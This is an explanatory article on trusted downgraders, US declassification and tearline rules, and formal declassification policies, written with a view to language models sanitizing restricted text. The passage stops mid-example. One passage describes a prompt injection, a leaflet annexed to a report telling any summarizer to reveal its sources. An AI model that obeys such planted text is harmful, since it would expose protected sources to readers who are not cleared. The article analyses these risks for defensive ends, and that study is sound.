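# Trusted downgraders, declassification policies and language models as sanitizers of restricted text

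## Why restricted systems need a trusted releaser

A trusted downgrader is a person or program with authority to take information out of a restricted store and pass part of it to people who may not see the rest. The term comes from multilevel security, the branch of computer security that deals with machines holding information at several grades of secrecy for users with different permissions. The United States military paid for much of the early work, which began in the 1960s, when few offices could afford a separate computer for each grade. That work produced two rules that together let information move towards greater secrecy but never back. An organisation that keeps both rules strictly cannot use secret information to warn an ally, or open a restricted archive, so it needs a person or program that is allowed to break one of them. This has usually been an official, and sometimes a small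 program with a narrow task. Language models are now candidates for the job because they can read a document and write a new version of it.

### Levels, labels and clearances

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) lists the four levels of the American military system in rising order of their effect on national security: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A document is labeled with its level, called its classification. A person has a clearance, which an agency grants after investigating that person's background. Some subjects also have compartments, so a report marked "Secret, Nuclear" is open only to readers who have a Secret clearance and have been admitted to the nuclear compartment. Caveats add further restrictions, such as ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means that the originator must approve any further distribution. Even a reader with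 all the right clearances must have a job-related reason to see a document, a requirement called "need to know".

One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. A Top Secret label with no compartments therefore does not dominate "Secret, Nuclear", although its level is higher.

A document normally takes the level of the most sensitive thing in it, while single paragraphs may have lower labels. Landwehr notes an exception, which is that a combination can be more sensitive than any of its parts. This matters to anyone who releases text piece by piece. In his example, a picture of the Statue of Liberty is unclassified, and so might be the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" on its own, but the two together could be top secret. Spotting such combinations is the aggregation problem.

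### No read up, no write down

The labels worked tolerably well for paper documents because, as Landwehr observes, the tools for producing those documents were passive. A program, however, can copy a document for someone other than its user. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) describes an attack that uses a macro, a small program inside a word-processing file. The attacker hides the macro in a Confidential document and asks a colleague with a Top Secret clearance to look at it. When the colleague opens the file, the macro runs with the colleague's permissions and copies the colleague's Top Secret files to a place where the attacker can read them. Such a hidden function is called a Trojan horse. Vetting the colleague would not prevent the attack, because the colleague has done nothing wrong.

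David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research contractor MITRE, published a model in 1973 that blocks this attack. In it, subjects (users and the programs that run for them) act on objects (mostly files), and each subject and object has a level. The first rule, the simple security property, is "no read up":

- A program running at Secret may read a Confidential file.
- It may read a Secret file.
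- It may not read a Top Secret file.

The second, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), is "no write down":

- A program running at Secret may write to a Top Secret file.
- It may write to a Secret file.
- It may not write to a Confidential file, however harmless the words.

Together, the rules stop the macro from copying the secrets into the attacker's Confidential file. The macro cannot write to that file during a Top Secret session, and it cannot read the secrets during a Confidential one.

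McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), restates the model in close to its original notation. The state of the system includes a set of triples (s, o, x), each recording that subject s now has access to object o in mode x. Let f_s(s) be the subject's clearance, f_c(s) the level at which it is currently working, f_o(o) the object's classification, and ≥ mean "dominates". The simple security property requires f_s(s) ≥ f_o(o) whenever x is read or write. The *-property requires:

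- f_c(s) ≥ f_o(o) if x is read;
- f_c(s) = f_o(o) if x is write, a mode that includes reading;
- f_c(s) ≤ f_o(o) if x is append, which adds to a file without showing its contents.

Another property covers need-to-know permissions, which a table lists for each pair of subject and object. None of these conditions refer to what the subject writes, so the system compares labels and never has to read the text. This makes the rules practical to enforce, but it also causes the problem described below.

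The current level f_c lets somebody with a Top Secret clearance write an ordinary email by working in a low session, where no program can read a Top Secret file. But software cannot stop that person from typing Top Secret material they remember. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* justifies the ban on writing to lower levels on the grounds that the human mind holds a jumble of sensitive material that does not sort neatly by level. Agencies rely on background investigations and legal penalties to keep people from disclosing what they remember.

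### Why everything drifts upward

Suppose an analyst opens a Secret report, deletes every sensitive sentence and saves the one remaining line, which gives the opening hours of a harbour office. Because the editing program has read a Secret file, it can write only at Secret or above, so the opening hours are labelled Secret, as is anything a program later makes from them. According to Cryptosmith, multilevel systems tended to fill with such overclassified documents, and users kept asking for a way to lower the labels.

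The high-water mark, an older scheme that Clark Weissman introduced in 1969, shows the drift in an extreme form. Users may open any object below their own level, but the system then relabels the object to the highest level open at the time. If somebody writing a Confidential document looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when a colleague checks a spelling for a Secret report, and Top Secret when someone consults it for the daily Top Secret briefing. After that, nobody without a Top Secret clearance can use the dictionary, even though no secret was ever added to it.

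Many organisations avoid having to separate classification levels inside a machine by running it at "system high". Every user is cleared for the most sensitive data on the system, but not every user needs to know all of it, so ordinary file permissions keep projects apart. The problem then arises when data has to leave the machine. Because nothing in the machine reliably separates the levels, staff must treat every file, even a canteen menu, as if it had the highest level present until a reviewer releases it. They can't rely on an "Unclassified" mark, because faulty or hostile software could have set the mark or hidden other data in the file.

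### The exception in the model

Bell and LaPadula's own model exempts some subjects, called trusted subjects, from the *-property. Their 1976 report, *Secure Computer System: Unified Exposition and Multics Interpretation*, gathered material from three earlier documents for the engineers designing a secure version of Multics, a large time-sharing system. Its entry in IEEE TCSP's *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I* lists "trusted subject" as a keyword. By McLean's definition, the *-property applies relative to a chosen set of subjects, S′, and every subject outside S′ is trusted. A trusted subject must still obey "no read up" and the need-to-know table, but it may read a Secret file and write an unclassified one.

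Formally, a subject is trusted only because the designer leaves it out of the set of subjects that must obey the *-property, and the model then counts the system as secure whatever that subject copies downward. The best-known proof about the model, the "Basic Security Theorem", states roughly that a system which starts in a secure state and makes only permitted changes will stay secure. Many people took it as a reason to prefer Bell and LaPadula's model to others. McLean reversed the *-property, so that subjects could copy secrets into unclassified files (the example is the *Washington Post*), and proved the same theorem for the result. The theorem holds for almost any definition of "secure", because it depends only on checking states one after another. It therefore gives no reason to trust a component that the rules exempt.

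A component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if there is good reason to believe it will not fail. An official who is given the release stamp is trusted from that moment, competent or not. Whether the official is trustworthy depends on assurance, which is the evidence that a component does what the security policy needs, under attack as well as in normal use. Bell and LaPadula's exception assumes that somebody has gathered this evidence, but their mathematical model does not cover how to gather it.

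A system's trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure can break its security policy. Designers try to keep it small enough for outsiders to examine properly. In the strongest products under the US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, the "Orange Book", most components can be completely untrusted, according to the abstract that IEEE TCSP reproduces. Every trusted subject makes the base larger, including a downgrader, which sits at the point where secrets leave the system.

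Cryptosmith describes "sensor to shooter" systems, which were meant to turn highly classified intelligence into orders for combat units whose radios received nothing above Secret. The "no write down" rule forbids that flow, so developers added downgraders, privileged programs that bypassed the rule. Downgraders were convenient, but customers could see from them that working systems did not rest entirely on the mechanisms that had cost so much to build and validate, and military interest in buying such systems fell further.

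### What a releaser does to a text

Consider an invented Secret report about the invented port of Ardell:

> On 3 June an officer of the Corvanian service met a source inside the Ardell port authority. The source said that dockworkers will strike next week, from 10 June, and that the container terminal will probably close for about four days.

Partner governments may learn of the likely disruption and its timing, but not of the source, the meeting or the Corvanian service. This is the release rule, which states what information may go to which readers and under what conditions. The Secret report is the source text, and the lower-cleared reader is an official in a partner government who may see the release but not the source text. An acceptable release might read: "Disruption is likely at the Ardell container terminal from 10 June, for about four days." Whether the rule also allows the word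 "strike" is a matter of interpretation.

Several terms for the releaser's work have different meanings. Downgrading, in Landwehr's usage, gives a document a lower label without changing its contents, which is right when the first label was too high but would do serious harm at Ardell. Sanitization changes a text so that it can be released, by deletion, replacement or rewriting. Redaction is sanitization by removal only. For example, a censor blacks out the first sentence and the words "The source said that" and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers on information flow use "declassification" for any deliberate release to readers whom the ordinary rules would exclude, while in government it also means formally ending a document's classified status. Releasing the Ardell warning could count as declassification in the researchers' sense even if it reached the partners with a Confidential stamp.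 A downgrader is any trusted subject, human or program, whose job is to move information to a lower level by any of these means.

A releaser can disclose too much or too little. If the warning mentions a Corvanian officer, restricted information has reached a lower-cleared reader against the release rule, which is a release error. If the releaser sends nothing out of caution, that is over-withholding, and the partners' ships sail into a closed port. Noninterference, the strictest formal standard of secrecy, requires that changing the restricted inputs never change what the lower-cleared reader observes. Under that standard, the releaser could only stay silent or send a message fixed in advance.

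Landwehr uses the term "sanitization problem" for deciding when a text has lost enough of its sensitive content, and assigns that decision jointly to the document's author and a security officer. Ardell shows why it takes judgement. If only six people in the port authority knew the strike would begin on 10 June, the date alone helps identify the source, yet the release rule expressly allows it. A guard, a device between two networks that passes only content meeting a set policy, can use a list of forbidden words to block "Corvanian", but the list will not catch the date.

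### A language model as the candidate

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, which here would include the source text, the release rule and the draft. Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same report can therefore produce a clean warning on one run and, on the next, a warning that begins "According to a port official". Operators can set the software to always take the most likely token, which removes the randomness from the draw, but the result still depends on the exact wording of the input in ways that are hard to predict. The release rule only shifts the probabilities, so a model has an error rate, unlike a conventional program that deletes a field named SOURCE every time. If a model makes an average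 of one release error per thousand documents, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a thousand documents is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to give one. At Ardell, it might be a line in a union leaflet, attached to the report as an annex, that instructs any automatic summarizer to state where its information came from. Bell and LaPadula's rules don't keep the leaflet out, because they let information flow upward freely. According to Cryptosmith, Fred Cohen exploited this upward flow in 1984 to demonstrate that a virus planted at the unclassified level of a Bell-LaPadula system could spread rapidly through all the levels above. The "no write down" rule would still stop an ordinary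 Secret program from passing information to a lower level, but a trusted subject is exempt from that rule.

The argument for considering a language model is that the work consists of reading and writing. A releaser needs knowledge of the world that a word filter lacks, for example to see that "a port official" gives too much away, or that only an insider would know the strike would last four days. Human reviewers have that knowledge, but they read slowly. However, the trusted computing base is meant to be small and open to inspection, and a language model consists of billions of learned numbers that no evaluator can check line by line. The model also processes the secret and the harmless facts together as it writes, much like the official with the jumbled mind. That official has passed a background investigation and can go to prison, but neither safeguard applies to a program, so its assurance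 has to come from somewhere else. This leaves open whether a language model may hold the trusted subject's exception.

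## How people decide and write what may be released

Officials have long had the exception that a language model would need to release restricted text, and governments have written detailed rules for using it. In the United States, the main rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). President Barack Obama signed the order, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees it. No later order has replaced it, and in August 2026 ISOO was still using it to decide which agencies may keep records closed after 25 years (ISOO, 2026).

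### Who may lower a label

Only an "original classification authority" can decide that information needs protection. The President, the Vice President and agency heads have this power, and they can delegate it in writing. Whoever uses it must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if they are unsure which level applies, they must choose the lower one. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

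The power to declassify or downgrade information belongs to the official who made the original classification decision, to a successor or supervisor who is also an original classification authority, or to someone who holds a written delegation from the originating agency. An analyst elsewhere who is certain that a Secret paragraph is harmless may challenge its label but may not remove it. An agency head can also release information that still qualifies for protection if the public interest in it outweighs the likely damage. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress or the President makes the final decision on some intelligence records.

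Far more people copy classification labels than set them. Under the order, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information is a derivative classifier, who needs no special authority but must carry the source's markings forward. The last government-wide counts, from 2017, were 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026).

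A derivative classifier may produce an unclassified page from a Secret file by copying only a paragraph marked (U), for unclassified, such as the one with the harbour office's opening hours. Bell and LaPadula's model denies ordinary programs this freedom. The order relies on the classifier to copy the right paragraph, and each derivative document must carry the classifier's name or personal identifier. Someone would presumably have to answer for a language model's summary in the same way. ISOO (2026) reminded agencies in March that the order's handling rules already cover classified information in AI systems.

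### From judgement to guide entry

Classification guides pass original classification decisions on to derivative classifiers. An official with the necessary authority must approve each guide personally and in writing. NASA (2014), in its handbook for guide writers, says the purpose is for people who did not make the original decision to classify information properly and uniformly. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the binding directive that implements the order, sets the minimum contents. A guide must name its subject, the responsible official and a person to contact with questions. It must also state precisely each element of information to protect, with its classification level, the reason for classifying it, any handling caveats and a date or event for declassification.

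A Corvanian guide in the American format might contain these entries for Ardell:

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a human source, or details that could reveal it | Secret | Intelligence sources | Up to 75 years |
| Any meeting between the Corvanian service and people at Ardell | Secret | Intelligence activities | 25 years |
| Likely disruption at the port, and its timing | Confidential, releasable to partner governments | Foreign relations | When the disruption ends |

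The entries settle most of the Ardell report quickly. However, the date of 10 June falls under both the last entry, because it is the timing of the disruption, and the first, because only six people knew it. The table does not rank one entry above the other. For the related problem of aggregation, ISOO's directive refers any case that existing guidance does not cover to an original classification authority. A sensible derivative classifier would refer the date there too.

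Guides also go out of date. Agencies use separate declassification guides for old records, and ISOO's directive requires them to review and update these guides at least every five years. But according to ISOO's list, the approved guides of the CIA and the State Department in August 2026 both dated from December 2018.

### Reviewing a record

New information stays closed until somebody acts to release it, but a record of permanent historical value opens automatically on 31 December of the year it turns 25, even if nobody has read it, unless an exemption applies. The order has nine categories of exemption, which include human sources, weapons of mass destruction, codes and serious harm to foreign relations. To use one, an agency must describe the specific information in a declassification guide and get approval from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials.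 An agency cannot exempt whole types of document, and the criteria become stricter for records it wants to keep closed past 50 or 75 years.

Members of the public can also ask for a particular document. Suppose a historian requests the Ardell report after 30 years. The reviewer compares each statement in it with the declassification guide and marks what an exemption covers. That includes the source and the meeting but not the strike, which newspapers will have covered at the time. The reviewer must cite a reason for each redaction and release any remaining portion that makes a coherent segment, unless the cuts would clearly distort the document's meaning. The agency has a year to decide. If it refuses, the historian can appeal within the agency and then to the panel.

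A record often includes information from several agencies. The reviewer must then make a referral, a request that another agency review its own information. ISOO's August notice limits referrals to information that the other agency has permission to exempt. The United States Mint, for example, may protect only emergency plans and the vulnerabilities of installations and similar systems after 25 years, so reviewers should not refer diplomatic information to it. A month earlier, ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) gave reviewers new guidance on which historical information the State Department needs to see. If the National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, refers a record and the other agency does not decide within a year, that agency's information is automatically declassified. Nuclear weapons information goes to the Department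 of Energy and is never automatically declassified.

These limits address a bottleneck. The National Archives generally cannot declassify other agencies' records on its own, and one agency may pass parts of a document to several others, each with its own slow review. Harper largely blames this process for releases that stall for decades.

### Writing a tearline

The Ardell warning would be useless after 25 years. For current intelligence, agencies write tearlines, parts of a report that a reader can detach, literally or figuratively, and share more widely than the rest. Congress endorsed the technique in a 2004 intelligence law (Aftergood, 2012, *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the detailed rules. Its September 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, defines a tearline as text that gives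 the substance of a more restricted report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The tearline's facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. The directive was still on ODNI's list of *Intelligence Community Directives* in April 2026. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) adds that writers should use the lowest classification that still protects the sources.

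A tearline for Ardell might read:

> CONFIDENTIAL, releasable to partner governments. Disruption is likely at the Ardell container terminal from 10 June. The terminal will probably close for about four days. The credibility of the reporting is undetermined.

Each omission from the Secret report has its own reason:

- **"On 3 June"** is the date of the meeting. An investigator could compare it with travel records or the port's visitor log.
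- **"An officer of the Corvanian service met"** shows that the information came from a person rather than an intercepted call, and which service that person helps.
- **"A source inside the Ardell port authority"** reduces the suspects to one organisation's staff.
- **"The source said that"** again points to a person. Without it, however, one person's claim could pass for established fact, so the tearline needs "likely" and the line on credibility.
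- **"Next week"** adds nothing for a reader who has the date, but it shows that the service had the information in the week before the strike.
- **"Dockworkers will strike"** gives a cause, and the release rule clearly allows only the disruption and its timing. The partners lose something here, because a union can call off a strike at the last minute.

The credibility line is based on the directive's rules for unevaluated threats inside the United States. Writers must use "undetermined" when they know too little to assess the source, and "potentially credible" when the agency has a basis for trusting it. The Ardell report gives no such basis. Calling the source "well placed" would help the partners more, but it would also point towards the port authority.

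A recipient may propose other wording, but the originating agency must approve it. The directive generally allows seven days for a routine request, so a partner that asked on 3 June might get an answer on 10 June, as the strike began. The 24-hour procedure is for imminent threats to Americans or the United States. To avoid the wait for a request, agencies must attach a tearline from the start to most threat reports marked ORCON (originator controlled).

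### What each form costs

If the release rule does allow the word "strike", the service has two other ways to share the Ardell report. A redacted original would look like this:

> ████████████████████████████████████████ dockworkers will strike █████████, from 10 June, and that the container terminal will probably close for about four days.

Canadian review bodies often replace the removed passage with a short description in square brackets. In their style, the report might become:

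> [\*\*\* This passage describes how the service obtained the information. \*\*\*] Dockworkers will strike from 10 June, and the container terminal will probably close for about four days.

In *AI and Declassification* (2024), Adam Klein, a former chairman of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, considers black boxes the most credible option because readers see the original document and how much of it is missing. But black boxes also leave the most clues. The size of a box can show how many characters it covers, and the surrounding words narrow the possibilities. A language model may be good at exploiting these clues. At Ardell, the stray "and that" suggests that the box hides something like "said that", and therefore a speaker.

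Brackets conceal the length of the missing passage and let the author repair the grammar, but readers must trust the description inside them. Klein therefore wants the court or oversight body that wrote the document to draft the bracketed text, and the agency that guards the secret to check only that the text is safe to publish. He would use brackets only for new documents, since inserting them in a historical record changes the record.

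A tearline leaves the fewest clues because it need not show where anything is missing, but its reader cannot tell a careful summary from a misleading one. Klein expects the public to put little trust in summaries released in place of documents. Officials in a partner government are in a better position because they can ask the originator questions and compare the warning with what then happens at the port. Aftergood points out that the 2012 directive does not explicitly extend to sharing with the public.

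### Secrets in records already open

The best-documented check on human reviewers in the United States concerns nuclear secrets. From 1999, the Department of Energy searched records that other agencies had opened to the public at the National Archives. It looked for Restricted Data, such as weapon designs, and Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their yields and storage sites. Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. Under the department's reading of the rules, each page it found had been released in error.

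| Date of report | Pages re-examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | About 100 million | 840 | 0.0008%, or 1 in 119,000 |
| August 2006 | More than 465,000 | 736 | 0.16%, or 1 in 630 |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400 |

The figures come from the Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001), Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006), and the department's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). The highest share is nearly 190 times the lowest, most likely because the reviews covered different files. In 2001 the department planned to find the series of files most likely to contain nuclear secrets and examine those in detail. The 2007 discoveries all came from seven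 groups of State Department and Army documents from 1950 to 1966, and one group of Army documents from 1965 accounted for 526 of the 1,193 pages. With the same skill and care, a reviewer could make many errors in that group and almost none in a year of consular correspondence.

The shares are also a poor measure of skill because they divide the errors by all the open pages, most of which never contained a nuclear secret. Recall is the share of truly sensitive items that a reviewer finds, so it divides by the sensitive pages alone. If the original reviewers held back 10,000 nuclear pages in the 2007 files and missed 1,193, their recall was about 89 per cent. If they held back only 1,193, it was 50 per cent. The department's reports do not give the number held back, and its own searchers may have missed pages too. The 2007 report attributes a falling error rate to better training, but these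 three shares cannot confirm that because each covers different files.

Reviewers often worked from improperly marked documents, which the department thought might have contributed to the releases. The markings were improper on 225 of the 288 documents in the 2001 report and 307 of the 515 in 2007. Some of the contents were still dangerous despite their age. The department argued that early weapon designs would be the most useful to a country or group building its first bomb because they were simpler.

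There is no single human error rate for this work that a language model could be measured against. To compare a model with human reviewers fairly, evaluators would first decide which pages are sensitive, then give both the same files.

### Disagreement and over-withholding

That last condition is hard to meet, because qualified people disagree about the same page. State Department or National Archives staff had opened all 515 documents in the 2007 report, and the Department of Energy closed them again. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for open records, had criticised the programme a year earlier. By then it had cost nearly $22 million, or almost $8,000 for each of the 2,766 documents it had found. Aftergood quotes Burr as accepting the case for retrieving design secrets but arguing that the department was also impounding documents with little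 or no sensitivity. Some of the "errors" in the table may therefore be disagreements about the rule.

Similar conflicts arise outside nuclear matters. According to Harper at the Knight First Amendment Institute, it is not unusual for the CIA to overrule the State Department's approval of a document for release. She blames the lack of objective standards for "damage to the national security", but does not count how often the CIA overrules such approvals. The appeals panel can settle such questions for the whole government, and agencies must write its rulings into their guides. But ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) puts the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals. More than half are there because an agency missed a deadline, so some of the information stays closed even though nobody has decided that it should.

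Over-withholding is harder to measure than release errors because the evidence is in the closed files. Outsiders usually see it only when a withheld passage later becomes public. The Canadian blog Lux Ex Umbra (2024) describes one such case in a watchdog's 2021 report on privacy incidents at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The agency oversaw the redactions, and some of the hidden details later became visible. The blog's author concluded that these details supported a suspicion that officials sometimes withhold information for reasons the access law does not allow.

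A late release does not prove that earlier refusals were wrong, because secrets become less sensitive over time. On 11 September 2026, the US government opened records about the attacks of 2001, including an intelligence summary from the President's Daily Brief. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) notes that the board, which advises the government on declassification, had pressed for this for nearly two decades. The records' safe release in 2026 does not show whether they could have been released safely in 2010.

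This uncertainty also affects automated review. Klein reports that the State Department has trained models on its reviewers' past decisions to help it release old diplomatic cables. If those reviewers withheld harmless passages, a model can learn to withhold similar ones, and a test that uses the reviewers' decisions as the answer key will score this as correct.

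## Stating the release rule formally

Two reviewers can apply the same classification guide to the same page and disagree. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have tried to rule out such disagreement by writing release rules as mathematical conditions that a program either meets or fails. They began with a complete ban on information flows from secret to public, then looked for ways to allow exceptions, which proved much harder to state than the ban.

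### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it in terms of groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. Unlike Bell and LaPadula's rules, which describe a mechanism, noninterference describes the result and leaves the mechanism open.

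For a single program, the definition compares two runs. Let M₁ and M₂ be two memories, each of which gives every variable a value before the program c starts. Some variables are secret and the rest are public. Write M₁ =ᴸ M₂ if the memories agree on all the public variables, whatever their secrets. Write ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ᴸ ⟨M₂, c⟩ if the two runs, whenever both finish, end with the same public values. In this notation, which simplifies that of Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004), a program satisfies noninterference if:

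> for all M₁ and M₂: if M₁ =ᴸ M₂, then ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ᴸ ⟨M₂, c⟩

In other words, changing only the secrets never changes the public result. A program can break this rule without copying a secret anywhere, for example by printing "yes" only when a secret salary exceeds 50,000. The definition covers only pairs of runs that both finish, so a program that stops for some secrets and runs forever for others can pass, even though anyone watching can tell the two cases apart.

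Suppose the Ardell port authority pays Ana 30,000, Ben 40,000 and Carla 50,000. It may publish the average but no one's individual salary. In thousands, the program is:

```
avg := (ana + ben + carla) / 3
```

The result is 40. If Ana's salary rises to 60, the result becomes 50. Changing only a secret has changed the public result, so the program violates noninterference.

Every useful release violates noninterference, because its public result depends at least partly on the secrets, so some two sets of secrets give different results. Even a login screen violates it, because a user whose guess is refused learns that the guess was wrong. A release rule therefore has to weaken noninterference by some stated amount, and researchers call such a rule a declassification policy.

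### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification* (2009), sort these policies by what information is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The American classification rules cover all four in ordinary language. A classification guide lists the elements of information, certain officials may lower a label, referrals send records through particular offices, and most old records open on a fixed date. A guide also gives reasons, but Sabelfeld and Sands leave "why" for the system's designers to settle before anyone writes the code.

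A policy that covers only one aspect of release can fail on another. In one of their examples, a shop may log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number. This rule limits what the shop may log but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who requests different digits at each purchase can collect the whole number.

Some recent software for language-model agents combines several answers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that requires a person to approve certain highly sensitive transmissions. Each approval permits one transmission of an exact piece of content from one sender to one recipient.

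### What goes out

Sabelfeld and Myers's policy, delimited release, lets a programmer mark the expressions whose values may become public. They call these expressions escape hatches. The salary program becomes:

```
avg := declassify((ana + ben + carla) / 3)
```

The word `declassify` has no effect on the calculation. It only marks the value as releasable. A program with escape hatches e₁ to eₙ satisfies delimited release if:

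> for all M₁ and M₂: if M₁ =ᴸ M₂ and each eᵢ has the same value in M₁ as in M₂, then ⟨M₁, c⟩ ≈ᴸ ⟨M₂, c⟩

The reader may learn the values of the escape hatches and nothing more about the secrets. Two salary lists with the same average must therefore give the same public result. The program meets this requirement and gives 40 for both (30, 40, 50) and (50, 40, 30), so the reader cannot tell whether Ana or Carla earns more.

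Now suppose a dishonest programmer overwrites the list first:

```
ben := ana
carla := ana
avg := declassify((ana + ben + carla) / 3)
```

The last line is unchanged, but it now averages three copies of Ana's salary. The program publishes 30 for the first list and 50 for the second. Both lists had an average of 40 at the start, so delimited release requires the same result for both, and the program fails. Delimited release catches this because, as Lux and Mantel (2009) explain, an escape hatch refers to the expression's value in the initial state, before the program has changed anything. A cruder rule that only checked for `declassify` around an approved formula would accept the program.

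Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack. In another of their examples, an electronic wallet may reveal whether it holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker's program tests whether the balance is at least 8, subtracts 8 if so, and repeats the step with 4, 2 and 1. If the wallet holds 13, the results are yes, yes, no and yes, so the attacker can recover the balance by adding 8, 4 and 1. The program fails delimited release because it reveals the whole balance when the programmer marked only a comparison for release.

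A compiler can check for both attacks before the program runs. Sabelfeld and Myers give a type system (a set of rules for checking program text) that forbids changing any variable before an escape hatch uses it. They prove that any program that passes this check satisfies delimited release. But the check also rejects some safe programs. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with a record of whether it is odd or even and then releases that record, even though the mark on the release would have allowed the number itself.

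Delimited release does not protect against a badly chosen escape hatch, so the aggregation problem can recur. Suppose the port authority marks two averages as releasable, one for all three employees and one for Ben and Carla. If the averages are 40 and 45, anyone can work out that Ana earns 3 × 40 − 2 × 45 = 30. The program still satisfies delimited release because it publishes only marked values.

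Encryption causes a different problem. If a programmer marks the encrypted form of a salary as releasable, the definition also allows the program to publish the salary itself. With a fixed key, each salary has its own encrypted form, so two memories that agree on the encrypted form must also agree on the salary. The definition doesn't account for how hard the encryption is to reverse.

Relaxed noninterference, which Li and Zdancewic (2005), in *Downgrading Policies and Relaxed Noninterference*, proposed, states the rule as a list of permitted functions. For the port authority, the list would hold only m = (ana + ben + carla) / 3. A program is acceptable if certain fixed rules of equivalence can turn it into the form

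> f(m₁, …, mₖ)

where each m is on the list and f contains no secrets. A program that prints whether the average exceeds 35 passes, because f only has to compare the average with 35. The overwritten average fails because it amounts to Ana's salary, which no f can recover from the true average.

This approach can also limit how a program releases a secret. For example, a rule may let a program release information about a password only by comparing it with a public guess. Under delimited release, a mark that allowed comparison with every possible guess would also allow the program to publish the password, because the answers together identify it. Li and Zdancewic's rules of equivalence distinguish comparing the password from publishing it. The rules do accept a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the password and then prints it, but Li and Zdancewic reply that this takes time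 exponential in the password's length.

They also point out that the list of permitted functions is usually several orders of magnitude shorter than the program, so people can examine the list instead. Someone must examine the list, because their method only checks the program against it.

### Who controls the release

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001 for programs that outsiders can influence. A passive attacker only watches the program, while an active attacker also supplies some of its code or data. The program is robust if an active attacker can learn no more than a passive one. Let c[a] be the program with the attacker's contribution a. The condition is then:

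> for all a, a′ and all M₁ =ᴸ M₂: if ⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≈ᴸ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩, then ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ᴸ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩

Checking whether a program is robust takes four runs, one for each combination of two sets of secrets and two attacks. Suppose the port authority's website lets visitors choose whose salaries to average. A visitor who chooses all three employees gets 40 whether the salaries are (30, 40, 50) or (50, 40, 30). A visitor who chooses only Ana, whose salary is listed first, gets 30 in the first case and 50 in the second. The visitor's choice affects how much the site reveals, so the program is not robust. The port authority can fix this by choosing the group itself.

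However, robust declassification doesn't stop the port authority's own programmer from overwriting the list. No outsider influences that program, and Sabelfeld and Sands observe that the definition treats any leak as intended if an active attacker cannot affect it. Askarov and Myers (2010) also found that earlier versions of the definition automatically pass any program that never finishes, even if it leaks while it runs. Those versions therefore cannot catch leaks in servers, which run indefinitely.

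Most programs must also act on some untrusted data, such as a guess at a password. Deliberately treating such data as trusted is called endorsement, and it creates another vulnerability. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), an attacker who cannot influence the decision to release may still influence the released secret, and therefore how much the release reveals.

A sealed auction shows why it matters which data a program endorses. A bidder who cannot open a rival's envelope submits "the rival's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses this as an ordinary bid, the bidder has used a secret without reading it, and the published result will reveal it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) adds a condition called transparent endorsement, which allows the auctioneer to endorse only what the bidder could read. Nonmalleable information flow implies both robust declassification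 and transparent endorsement, and a type system can enforce it. The property does not limit what an untampered release reveals.

Some data has several owners, such as a record that must be referred to several agencies. *Decentralized Delimited Release* combines the owners' separate policies with protection against laundering. Its monitor checks the program as it runs, and owners can add policies during the run. The monitor is conservative, so it blocks some secure runs.

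### Where information may leave

Intransitive noninterference requires every downward flow to pass through a chosen component. In an ordinary multilevel policy, permission to flow is transitive, so if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C. A downgrader needs an intransitive policy, in which information may flow from Secret to the downgrader and from the downgrader to Unclassified, but never directly from Secret to Unclassified. This makes the downgrader part of the policy, whereas Bell and LaPadula exempted it from a rule.

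Consider four actions in order:

1. An analyst writes a Secret report.
2. The downgrader runs.
3. The analyst writes another Secret report.
4. An uncleared reader looks at the public files.

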